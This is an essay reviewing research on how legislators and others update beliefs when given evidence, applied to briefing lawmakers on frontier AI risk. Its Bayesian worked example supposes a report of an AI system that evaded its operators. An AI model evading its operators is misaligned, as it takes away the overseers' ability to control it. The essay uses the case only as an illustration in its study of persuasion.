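A study's minimum detectable effect is conventionally the smallest true effect that it would detect 80% of the time. This is about 2.8 standard errors, or 23 points here. Even if the emails had persuaded one legislator in ten, which would be a large effect for an email, the survey would most likely have found no statistically significant effect. If the stories had made people more likely to answer the survey, the groups that replied would also no longer have been comparable.

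The experiment in Hatz and colleagues' survey of local officials measured a related belief, about AI's overall effect up to 2100. But an official can expect that effect to be bad because of surveillance and misinformation, without having considered loss of control.

*Elite-Public Perceptual Dynamics on AI Governance*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, uses a conjoint experiment to compare legislative experts with ordinary citizens in South Korea. Participants in such an experiment typically choose between invented policies whose features vary at random, for instance a strict rule with a small fine and a loose rule with a large one. Their choices reveal which features they care about. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists related work with C. H. Chung and M. H. Kim on Korean legislative staffers, which is under review at a journal. Studies of this kind can help advocates decide what to ask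 for, but they measure existing preferences and don't test ways to change them.

An experiment on legislators' beliefs about frontier AI risk looks feasible. *A National Survey of State Legislators' Views on Health Infrastructure*, listed in a trial registry, randomises parts of a survey of US state legislators and measures their attitudes. In the Niskanen Center interview, Zelizer describes randomly assigning briefings on real bills inside a legislature. Campaigners also have the access such an experiment needs. According to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the group held 140 initial briefings in the UK, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff only. If it had randomly chosen whom to invite in the first half of the campaign and whom in the second, the people still waiting would have served as a control group.

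Without an experiment of this kind, even the direction of the average effect is uncertain. A briefing on extinction risk may convince many legislators, but it may also strike some as so far-fetched that they take the whole subject less seriously afterwards. No randomised trial has shown that legislators with firm views ignore evidence about frontier AI, or that a good briefing wins them over. The lack of published null results does not show that AI messages work, because researchers and campaign groups have less reason to write up a message that did nothing.

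Legislators with entrenched beliefs would be the hardest to learn about. In a hypothetical experiment, ControlAI would have briefed a random 126 of 252 parliamentarians and then asked all 252 to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the minimum detectable effect for the full sample would be about 9 points. If one in five held a firm view, there would be only about 25 such people in each half, and the minimum for them would be about 20 points. A null result among them wouldn't show that the briefing had failed to move them, because it could easily conceal a shift of 10 or 15 points.

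Reasonable people with well-founded beliefs should move only a little. The senator who had studied AI for years and gave his own estimate 19 times the weight of the briefing went from 10% to 12%. To reliably detect a two-point shift when answers vary this much, a researcher would need about 2,450 firm believers in each group, which together is two-thirds of the number of state legislators in the country. If the researcher also asks for everyone's estimate before the briefing, and those answers closely predict the later ones (a correlation of 0.9), the number falls to about 470 in each group. That is still far more firm believers than any one parliament is likely to contain.

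## Why firmly held beliefs resist evidence

A legislator who barely changes her mind after a good briefing may have sound reasons for her belief, or she may be protecting a belief she wants to keep. Psychologists have studied the second possibility for half a century, and people who cite their work often treat four different claims as one. The table applies each claim to an invented senator who thinks frontier AI is safe.

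| Claim | What the senator does |
|---|---|
| Belief perseverance | A company's safety test convinced her. The company admits that it made up the results, and she goes on believing them. |
| Biased assimilation | She reads two equally good studies, one for her view and one against it, and finds serious flaws only in the second. |
| Motivated reasoning | She wants AI to be safe, perhaps because her party opposes regulation, and this wish affects how she judges the evidence. |
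| Backfire | She reads strong evidence of danger and ends up surer than before that AI is safe. |

If backfire were common, briefing sceptics would do harm and advocates should avoid it. The other three would make a briefing less effective but still worth giving.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) ran two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them, falsely, that they had done well or badly. The researchers then admitted that they had fixed the scores in advance and at random. The students understood and accepted this, but the false scores still strongly affected how they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do next time.

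*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) showed that the same thing happens with beliefs about the world. Sixty Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. Half read that the successful one liked taking risks, and the other half read that he was cautious. Each student wrote a page explaining the connection between risk-taking and success. The researchers then told two-thirds of the students that they had invented the evidence and did not know the true relationship.

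Finally, the students estimated how much more often good firefighters choose the risky option than bad ones do. Among students who still trusted the cases, the two halves' average answers differed by 66 percentage points. The gap was still 37 points among those who knew the evidence was fictitious, although it should have vanished.

Writing an explanation seems to be part of why the belief persists. A student who has worked out why bold people make good firefighters still has that theory after the two cases are discredited. Anderson and colleagues ran a second experiment in which only some students wrote an explanation, and the results also suggested this.

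Nobody in these experiments had strong feelings about firefighting, so beliefs can persevere even when no party or identity is at stake. Perseverance can affect people who believe in AI risk as well as sceptics. If an advocate wins over a senator with a story about an AI incident, and journalists later find that the story was wrong, the senator may go on believing in the danger, especially if she has explained it in a speech. A correction alone may not be enough to change her mind. In the suicide-note experiments, Ross and colleagues generally removed people's false impressions of themselves when they also explained how such impressions outlive their evidence.

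### Two studies, two verdicts

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave two invented studies of capital punishment to 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported it and half of whom opposed it. One study found that capital punishment deters murder, and the other found that it does not. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) treat this experiment as the classic demonstration that people interpret evidence to fit their views.

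The students rated how well the researchers had carried out each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that agreed with them 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated the one that agreed with them 1.8 points higher. Both groups also said the evidence had strengthened their original view.

When the students had seen only a study's main result, both groups reported moving towards it, whichever way it pointed. Opponents, for example, said they had moved slightly towards capital punishment after reading that it deters murder. But after they read about the methods, along with criticisms and replies, they said the same study had moved them the other way. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) offers a likely reason. It found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, look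 harder for objections to them, and therefore judge them weaker.

Motivated reasoning is one explanation for this pattern. Psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 article is the usual reference, and Charles Taber and Milton Lodge brought the idea into political science in 2006. According to this theory, people want to reach the right answer but often also want to reach a particular one. When the second desire is stronger, they readily accept arguments for the answer they want, argue against the rest, and look for information that supports it. However, biased assimilation can also happen when people have no preferred answer, and it is hard in practice to tell whether motivated reasoning is the cause.

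### The search for backfire

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published the best-known demonstration of backfire in 2010. They put corrections of false claims into mock news articles, and conservatives who read that investigators had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that such weapons existed. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tried to reproduce the result and could not. Guess and Coppock report that Wood and Porter ran 36 versions of the experiment on different issues and found backfire in one.

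A few other studies have found that corrections can backfire. In one, correcting a myth about vaccines made people who already disliked vaccines less willing to get one, and a later experiment found the same. Backfire is therefore probably real but rare.

Guess and Coppock also re-examined the capital punishment experiment and found two faults. Every student had read the same mixed evidence, so there was no control group to measure its effect. The students had also judged for themselves how much their views had changed, and people may be poor at this. When Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure with 118 people, both sides again reported that their views had hardened.

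Guess and Coppock then fixed the first fault by randomly assigning people to read two studies showing that capital punishment deters crime, two showing that it increases crime, or some other mixture. Everyone was asked for their views afterwards. According to the *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, 686 people took part. The table gives the estimated difference in views, on a seven-point scale, between people who read two studies in favour and people who read two against.

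| Outcome | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that it deters crime | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Support for it | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |

Both sides shifted their beliefs about deterrence equally far towards the evidence. But opponents' views on capital punishment itself hardly changed, perhaps because many of them would think it wrong even if it deterred crime.

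Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments. In the first, 2,122 Americans read evidence about gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The evidence barely changed an index of their preferred gun policies, but evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by about eight percentage points among people who had favoured them. In the second, videos about the minimum wage generally moved supporters, opponents and moderates toward the position each video argued for. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence.

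These averages could still hide some individuals who moved against the evidence. The one faint sign of backfire in the appendix came from people who thought gun control unimportant. Most theories of backfire predict the opposite, and the result may well be chance. Guess and Coppock also suspect that evidence could divide people where the two sides routinely insult each other, as they do in some legislatures.

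### Moving in parallel

Coppock (2021) argues from many experiments, in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* (published in 2022), that opposed groups usually respond to information in the same direction and by similar amounts, so the gap between them remains. The typical effect of an article or video is small, about five percentage points, and only a third to a half of it remains after ten days.

In one experiment, Coppock and two colleagues studied 518 policy professionals who resemble legislative staff, including Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. They showed some of them a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support for the tax by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats. Coppock concludes that both parties clearly moved in the same direction, which slightly overstates the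 evidence. The 95% interval for Democrats runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the article may not have changed their views, although a large backfire is unlikely. Less than half of the effect remained after ten days.

Coppock makes an exception for group cues, which are messages about who supports what. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. A briefing on a frontier AI bill that mentions which party sponsored it contains both evidence and a group cue, and the cue could reduce support among some of the audience even as the evidence increases it.

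He also thinks that researchers have mistaken dislike of a message for resistance to it. In his experiments, people's views moved toward an argument whether or not they liked it. A senator's hostility in a meeting therefore doesn't show that the meeting failed. She may think the briefing was poor and still rate the risk slightly higher than before.

### What a reasonable sceptic would do

Bayes' rule describes how a reasonable person should change a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

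new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose two senators read a report on an AI system that evaded its operators, and both think such a report is three times as likely if the risk of catastrophe is real. Before reading it, one senator thought there was a 2% chance that the risk was real, and the other thought there was a 30% chance.

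| | First senator | Second senator |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 2% | 30% |
| Odds before | 2/98 ≈ 0.020 | 30/70 ≈ 0.43 |
| Odds after (× 3) | 0.061 | 1.29 |
| Belief after | 5.8% | 56% |
| Change | 3.8 points | 26 points |

Both senators tripled their odds in response to the evidence. But on a seven-option survey running from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", the first senator would probably tick the same box before and after, and a researcher who saw only those answers might call him closed-minded.

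He can still be persuaded. Four independent pieces of evidence of this strength would take him from 2% to 62%. Four newspaper articles about one incident would not, because they count as one piece of evidence. Researchers could measure his progress by asking for probabilities and comparing odds, although an answer as low as 2% often just means "hardly any chance" and may not be precise enough for this.

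Distrust of the messenger makes the same evidence weaker. Suppose that an honest expert would warn the second senator with a probability of 60% if the risk were real and 20% if it were not, which again gives a ratio of three. The senator thinks there is an even chance that this expert is really a campaigner who would issue a warning whatever the facts. The ratio becomes

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.3

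and her belief rises from 30% to only 36%. If she were certain that he would warn her anyway, the ratio would be one and she should not move at all. An advocate in this position gains little by adding more evidence of her own, since the senator will discount that too. She would do better to find a messenger who has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

A reasonable person can hear an argument and become less convinced of its conclusion. If a well-funded campaign sends its best speaker to warn a senator about AI risk and the speaker has only a weak argument, she may infer that no strong one exists and lower her estimate of the risk. Guess and Coppock note that backlash is compatible with Bayesian reasoning, so even a confirmed case would not prove that anyone had reasoned badly.

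### Why behaviour alone seldom proves bias

Most people who read a study claiming that seat belts cause deaths would look for the mistake before changing their minds. This is reasonable because they already have good reasons to think that seat belts save lives, so a study that disagrees is more likely than most to contain an error. The students who criticised the unwelcome study of capital punishment may have reasoned the same way. A Bayesian can rate an unwelcome study poorly and still move slightly towards its conclusion, which is consistent with both the low ratings and the parallel movement.

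To show that someone is biased, a researcher has to know how much weight the evidence deserved. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, distinguishes three ways people might decide how much weight to give evidence. In Bayesian reasoning, they judge the evidence by standards of truth that do not depend on what they already believe. In confirmation bias, they judge it by their existing belief, in effect counting that belief twice. In politically motivated reasoning, they judge it by their political leanings. Those leanings usually shaped the existing belief too, so an observer who sees a Republican dismiss a study on AI risk may be unable to tell which of the three occurred.

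Parallel movement counts against the strongest versions of motivated reasoning, but it doesn't settle the question either, because people could move in the right direction and still move less than they should. Coppock seems aware of this. He called his chapter on what the experiments imply for theories of reasoning "probably the shakiest portion" of the manuscript when he sent it to colleagues.

The perseverance experiments avoid this difficulty because they use made-up evidence, which deserves no weight. Any effect that remains after participants learn it was made up is therefore an error. With genuine evidence, researchers could instead vary what people would like to be true while keeping the evidence the same. For example, every legislator could read the same report of an AI incident. A separate note would tell a random half that the most likely remedy is a new federal licensing agency,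 and the rest that it is compulsory insurance. The remedy has no bearing on how dangerous the system was. If Republicans told about the agency judged the system less dangerous than Republicans told about insurance did, their dislike of the agency would be affecting their view of the facts. The note should come from a different source than the report, because otherwise the first group might rate the danger lower only because they trusted the report less.

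Researchers can also ask legislators beforehand how probable a certain test result would be if the risk were real, and how probable if it were not. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. The researchers then show the legislators the result and check whether they change their views as much as that ratio implies. A legislator who does so after good news but not after bad news is probably reasoning towards a conclusion she wants.

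### How facts weaken conspiracy beliefs

People who believe conspiracy theories are thought to be among the hardest to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this on 2,193 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The average rating was just over 80. Participants then exchanged messages with an AI system that addressed their specific reasons, and rated their confidence again.

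Costello and colleagues had shown in a 2024 study that such conversations work and that the effect lasts at least two months. To find out why, they changed one feature of the conversations at a time in the first of two new experiments.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI's replies cut to about half the length | 13.8 points |
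| Participant told that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so a neutral or friendly tone may still help somewhat. But a large effect required none of these features, though it apparently did require evidence with reasoning.

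In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by only 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic. A single message written for the participant lowered it by 11.8 points, which is encouraging for anyone who can get a letter to a legislator but not a meeting. Among participants who had leaned towards their theory, only 23% leaned against it after the standard conversation.

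Belief fell even in theories that mattered a great deal to people. It fell by 9.8 points for those theories and 14.7 points for others, but that difference could be due to chance. Belief fell further among people who trusted AI, as the Bayesian account predicts, but it still fell by about 11 points among those with low trust.

In the version without evidence, the AI was told to avoid facts. It used analogies, anecdotes and appeals to sympathy for victims instead, and these had little effect. In Schiff and Schiff's emails to state legislators, stories attracted about as much attention as facts. A story may therefore be a good way to get a meeting but a poor substitute for evidence once the meeting begins. The comparison is imperfect because the instruction also removed sources and precise claims, and a true story about an AI incident is itself evidence.

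Legislators are probably harder to persuade than these participants, who were online volunteers and changed their minds in private, with no party leader or voter watching. The participants' theories were also mostly ones that a well-informed opponent could answer with many established facts. Arguments about frontier AI risk depend partly on forecasts that experts dispute, and no fact can settle those the way the properties of steel can settle an argument about why a building collapsed.

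But many objections to frontier AI risk rest on narrower beliefs that evidence can change. The parliamentarian who trusted company boards to stop anything too risky, for example, might have been swayed by a few well-documented cases of boards that knew about a serious danger and let the company carry on.

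## Survey experiments on how politicians weigh evidence

Most of the evidence on firmly held beliefs comes from students and online volunteers, and politicians may behave differently. They handle evidence as part of their job, which might make them more careful readers, but they also have strong views and voters who expect them to stick to those views. In experiments on issues other than AI, Danish councillors often misread figures that went against their ideology, while Brazilian mayors gave up something they valued to see research findings and changed their minds in response. These results probably differ mostly because the two groups faced different questions.

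### A table with one right answer

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, emailed a survey to all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors in November 2014, and 954 answered. Councillors are responsible for schools, child care and care of the elderly, and Danish parties have long argued about how much of this work private companies should do. The researchers first measured each councillor's position on this. Later in the survey, they showed some councillors made-up figures for two schools and asked which school performed better.

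| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

The public school has more than twice as many satisfied parents, but a smaller share of its parents are satisfied:

107 / (107 + 32) = 77%, compared with 47 / (47 + 9) = 84%

A second group saw the same table with the numbers swapped, so that the public school was better. Two more groups saw the numbers under the names School A and School B. These names carry no ideological meaning, so the groups show how well councillors read such a table when politics cannot influence them. A parallel experiment gave other councillors figures on road maintenance. Across both experiments, between 73% and 77% of those who saw anonymous suppliers answered correctly, and their views on private provision made no significant difference.

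Labelling the suppliers as public or private changed this. The next table shows the share of correct answers, estimated from the study's regression, for councillors at both ends and in the middle of the ideological scale.

| Better supplier | Evidence most at odds with ideology | Councillor in the middle | Evidence most in line with ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private school | 56% | 88% | 98% |
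| Public school | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| Private road company | 38% | 70% | 89% |
| Public road service | 61% | 75% | 84% |

Councillors at the unfavourable end were therefore wrong 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 2% to 16% at the favourable end. The effect of ideology was statistically significant in every row except the last. Councillors in the middle did about as well as those who had seen anonymous suppliers. These figures depend, however, on the shape of the fitted curve.

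Baekgaard and colleagues gave the same survey to 1,006 Danish citizens in 2016. The citizens misread the school figures in the same way as the politicians but showed no clear bias about roads. The two samples did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that politicians interpret evidence better or worse than citizens do.

### What the wrong answers mean

Baekgaard and colleagues think motivated reasoning is the most likely explanation, but they accept that some councillors may have used the labels as a shortcut. A simple calculation shows how much a shortcut could explain. Suppose that half of the councillors work out the percentages and answer correctly whatever the labels say. The other half don't bother, and because the survey has no "don't know" option, they guess. When the schools are anonymous, half of the guesses are right, and the share of correct answers is

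50% + (0.5 × 50%) = 75%.

When the schools have labels, everyone who guesses picks the kind of school they prefer, so the share of correct answers is 100% if the evidence agrees with their ideology and 50% if it does not. These numbers are fairly close to the real ones, even though nobody in the example has seen the right answer and rejected it.

If councillors are guessing, someone briefing them can solve much of the problem by printing "84%" and "77%" on the page, but if they are rejecting answers they dislike, clearer figures will help much less. Baekgaard and colleagues did not design the experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They also didn't ask whether councillors had changed their general view of private provision, so their results are about how politicians read evidence and give little indication of how far it persuades them.

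### More evidence, and a demand for reasons

Baekgaard and colleagues expected politicians to give up a mistaken reading when enough evidence contradicts it. They tested this by showing councillors two providers' success rates in rehabilitation after injuries and operations. Councillors saw figures for one, three or five kinds of treatment. For each kind, the better provider succeeded with about 83% of patients and the other with about 75%.

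The extra rows did not reduce the bias. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between the strongest supporters of private and public provision grew from 28 points with one row to 50 points with five. Most of this growth came from supporters of private provision, whose share of correct answers rose from 77% to 92%. The share among supporters of public provision fell from about 49% to 42%, which could be due to chance. When the public provider was better, the growth in the gap was not statistically significant.

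It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that more evidence makes politicians cling harder to their views. Longer tables also take more work to read, which may have encouraged guessing. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, say they still expect evidence to affect political attitudes eventually, though not in the short term.

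Another possible remedy is to make politicians explain their answers, since having to give reasons often makes other people more careful. Researchers tested this with 889 Danish councillors, using similar figures on elderly care. They told some councillors to write an argument they could use with someone who thought the other supplier was better. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers.

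| | Evidence most at odds with ideology | Evidence most in line with ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no reasons required | 57% | 92% |
| Councillors, reasons required | 44% | 98% |
| Citizens, no reasons required | 32% | 83% |
| Citizens, reasons required | 47% | 81% |

Having to give reasons made councillors more biased. It seems to have made citizens less biased, although their change could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was larger than chance would explain. In a separate experiment, councillors who had to justify themselves spent 29 seconds looking at the figures, compared with 24 seconds for the rest, so they weren't simply careless.

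The effect appeared only among councillors who had served for at least five years, not among those elected the year before. Experienced councillors tended to cite the figures when they liked them and to raise other matters, such as fairness or staff training, when they did not. They may have learned to treat a request for reasons as a request to defend their side. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it needs to be tested again with new data. Many of the councillors were probably also in the first study, which was carried out in the same two months of 2014, so the two studies together are weaker evidence of bias than they might seem.

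### Mayors who paid for research

Brazilian municipal leaders responded to evidence much more readily. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) recruited 764 officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their municipality. They then received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give up some of them to learn the result of a real study of such a programme.

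On average, participants offered 45 tickets, worth very roughly $36, and 99% offered something. The researchers set the price at zero for most participants, so even those who had offered little usually saw the result. Participants then revised their estimates, on average giving about two-thirds of the weight to their old estimate and one-third to the study. At these weights, a mayor who had expected scores to rise by 0.5 standard deviations and then read a study that found a rise of 0.2 would have a new estimate of 0.4.

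Responses varied a lot around the average. 28% of participants did not change their estimates, and 15% moved theirs away from the study's result. Some of this variation is probably an artefact, because the survey recorded estimates only in steps of 0.1.

Hjort and colleagues also looked for confirmation bias, which would have made participants with high hopes for the programme respond more to results above their estimate, and those with low hopes respond more to results below it. The data leaned slightly the other way. Participants did give too little weight to the size of a study. One in Colombia covered about 11 times as many children as one in Jamaica, and on simple Bayesian assumptions it deserved about 11 times as much weight relative to a participant's own estimate, but participants gave it less than twice as much.

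A second experiment tested whether evidence changed policy. At a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research into letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned mayors and tax officials to ask whether their municipality sent reminders. In the control group, 32% did, and attending the session raised the rate by an estimated 10 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the effect could be much smaller. Averaged over everyone invited, the estimated effect was roughly four points. Tax officials' answers alone gave a similar estimate, which makes it less likely that mayors were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

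It is less clear whether the research itself persuaded anyone. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that such letters exist, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. They also chose a policy that was unusually easy to adopt, because the letters are cheap, bring in money and are not obviously sensitive politically.

### Good news, uncertainty and disappointing results

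A useful briefing on risk has to convey both what experts think and how sure they are. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether people take in the level of certainty. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, by which Vivalt and Coville mean government officials such as programme officers, not elected politicians. The rest were aid-agency staff and researchers.

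In the main test, participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results from two further studies, one of which lay two percentage points above or below their average estimate. Some also saw a narrow confidence interval, some a wide one and some none. Participants responded more to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. Together, these errors could lead them to expect an effect nearly 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. Their range for the true effect would also be 31% too narrow.

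Policymakers were initially more optimistic about the programmes than researchers and more confident in their expectations, although they knew less about them. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to new results, so policymakers' overconfidence may come from evidence they had seen before. Hjort and colleagues did not find that Brazilian officials responded more strongly to good news than to bad. It isn't clear why, but Vivalt and Coville may have detected this bias more easily because they recorded whole distributions of beliefs, while Hjort and colleagues recorded only best guesses.

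Vivalt and Coville also found that people neglected uncertainty less when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. An adviser could therefore write "based on 40 tests" or "based on 4,000 tests" beside a result, and expect more readers to notice the difference.

Accepting a result can also have unwelcome side effects. In a study reported in 2024, Guglielmo Briscese and John List showed US state policymakers a large experiment in which a common incentive to open college savings accounts had no effect. The policymakers had been too optimistic and revised their views, but they then became less interested in running further experiments.

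*Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2026) includes a pre-analysis plan for a new study of why people lose interest in experiments after a disappointing result. The participants are between 100 and 300 people who run state savings programmes, none of them recruited as legislators. A control group sees no results. A second group learns that telling employees how much their colleagues save did not lead them to save more. A third group gets the same result with an explanation of why the experiment was reliable. The explanation should help if people lose interest because they distrust the disappointing experiment, but make little difference if they dislike experiments that bring bad news.

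Participants divide an imaginary $100,000 budget between new trials and other uses. They also divide 100 lottery tickets between two prizes, a $1,000 gift to charity and help from University of Chicago researchers with evaluating a programme. They answer further questions about whether they fear bad press, budget cuts or damage to their reputation if an evaluation shows that their own programme failed.

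The study may be too small to be conclusive. With 300 people split into three equal groups, the smallest difference it could reliably detect between any two groups is about 0.4 standard deviations. With 100 people in total, it is about 0.7. If Briscese and List find no significant difference between the two groups that see the results, they plan to combine them, which would make the comparison with the control group more precise.

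### Why Danish and Brazilian politicians responded differently

Ideology probably explains much of the difference. Danish councillors interpreted the figures well when the suppliers were anonymous, so they could handle such evidence when it had no political meaning. The Brazilian officials faced a more practical question, since both supporters and opponents of a large public sector can wonder how much an early childhood programme raises test scores.

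The format of the evidence also differed, which makes it hard to say how much ideology explains. Danish councillors had to work out the answer from a table, while the Brazilian officials received a single number, "0.2", which their politics could lead them to ignore but not to misread. For a fairer comparison, researchers could tell Danish councillors directly that 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 77% with the other, then ask how much this changed their view of private schools in general.

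Officials' attachments also affect how they weigh evidence, though the kind of attachment may matter. In Denmark, councillors without a strong view on private provision made far fewer mistakes than those whose view the figures contradicted. In Brazil, officials whose municipalities had already run an early childhood programme offered more for the research than other officials. The administrators in Briscese and List's first study also revised their beliefs about a kind of programme they ran themselves. Officials seem more willing to revise a belief about a programme they have worked on than one tied to their ideology, but the countries and methods vary too much to support more than a tentative conclusion.

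The cost of a policy matters mainly for what politicians do after they have changed their minds. The only evidence that research changed policy concerns reminder letters. Hjort and colleagues did not measure whether anybody set up an early childhood programme, which would have cost far more than sending letters. Officials whose estimates had risen did offer more lottery tickets for practical advice on starting one, which is a sign of interest but a much smaller commitment than paying teachers.

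### Which conditions frontier AI risk meets

Participants in these studies did not read about AI, so applying the results to frontier AI risk requires judgement. Few legislators seem to have settled on an answer to the narrow question of whether people could lose control of an advanced system, so on that question most look more like the Brazilian officials. A clear, credible finding should therefore move many of them partway toward its conclusion.

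The debate over what to do about the risk is closer to the Danish argument over public and private services, because American legislators are already dividing over regulation. Researchers could adapt the Danish table to test whether this division affects how legislators read evidence. Some legislators would see invented counts of safety failures at two AI companies, one under a government licence and the other under voluntary standards. A control group would see the same counts for Company A and Company B. If ideology affected the answers only when the labels were visible, the argument over regulation would already be distorting how legislators read facts about safety.

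Rules for frontier AI are also harder to adopt than reminder letters. A Brazilian mayor can order the letters herself, but a legislator who becomes convinced of a danger still needs a majority. The rules can also cost companies a great deal, and those companies can lobby against them. Even if a briefing changed legislators' beliefs as much as the Brazilian research changed mayors' beliefs, it would probably lead to a new policy far less often.

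Evidence on frontier AI risk is harder to present than the trials that Hjort and colleagues could offer, because tests of current systems and disputed forecasts leave far more uncertainty. If legislators neglect that uncertainty, as Vivalt and Coville's participants did, a single test could make them too confident that AI is dangerous or that it is safe, depending on the result. Reassuring results might have the larger effect if people generally respond more to good news, but Vivalt and Coville studied hopes for aid programmes, and people may respond differently to evidence about a technology they fear.

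The Danish results are also a reason to brief legislators before they take a public position. An experienced member who must defend her stance in a hearing may use new evidence mainly to support it. She has more freedom to change her mind in a private meeting, before she has a position to defend.

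## Field experiments inside legislatures

In a field experiment, legislators receive real information in the course of their work, and researchers observe what they do next, usually from public records of bills and votes. By contrast, when Danish councillors misread a table in a survey, nothing depended on their answers, and nobody checked how they later voted. A few field experiments have changed legislators' public positions, mostly on little-known bills that the parties were not fighting over. Others found no effect, in some cases because hardly anyone read the message. Only Schiff and Schiff's email experiment concerned AI, and it measured just engagement.

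### Briefings on pending bills

The clearest positive result comes from Zelizer's briefings in a Southern state legislature, described in *Legislating while Learning* (2018), where each member heard about four bills drawn at random from 16. Zelizer worked there as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs. He included 76 of the 99 members of the lower house, for 1,216 member-bill pairs. All 76 agreed to meet him, and he briefed 74 in person, one by phone, and one through an assistant.

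Members received a one-page report on each bill and discussed it with Zelizer. One bill concerned a public scholarship that students lost after taking a certain number of courses. Officer training courses counted towards the limit, so a student training for the army or navy could lose two semesters of funding. The report on this bill described the current law, the problem, the proposed exemption and its cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

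He then looked at cosponsorship, in which a member publicly adds her name to a colleague's bill. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had been assigned to explain to them and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% interval: 1.1 to 9.6). This is a relative increase of more than 60%, but it amounts to about one extra signature for every five meetings.

Zelizer ran his experiment in a favourable setting. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. The legislature had also abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs some years earlier, and the median House member's cosponsorship of veterans' bills then fell from 12.5% to 4.7% of those bills. Zelizer thinks members had lost a source of information. An office that hears about AI every week would probably gain less from another briefing.

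Zelizer found that the briefings had similar effects for bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) and bills that didn't (5.2 points). This is evidence that the briefings did more than remind members that the bills existed, though only mild evidence because both figures are imprecise. A reminder should have made little difference for bills that reached the floor, since everyone presumably knew about those by the time of the vote.

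One of the 16 bills offers better evidence. It contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings covered it critically. Members who had heard the criticism were 16.5 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than the rest, 93% of whom supported it. The approximate 95% interval runs from −34 to +1 points, and Zelizer warns that he singled out this bill after the fact. Still, a mere reminder would not have lowered support. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some members may have kept objecting to a flaw that no longer existed, as students in the perseverance experiments kept believing theories after the evidence for them had been discredited.

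### Whether briefings only move the sympathetic

The briefings seemed to work best on members who often cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Among members who did so at an average rate, 10.7% cosponsored a bill after a briefing and 5.1% without one. The briefing made little difference among those who seldom supported the sponsor. Zelizer concludes that information polarised the legislature, because it persuaded only members who already leaned towards a bill.

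This would matter a lot for entrenched beliefs, but the evidence for it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The pattern is statistically significant only when Zelizer measures members' habits in the same session as the briefings, which could themselves have affected those habits. When he uses the previous session, the estimates are in the same direction but could easily be due to chance, partly because the comparison excludes new members.

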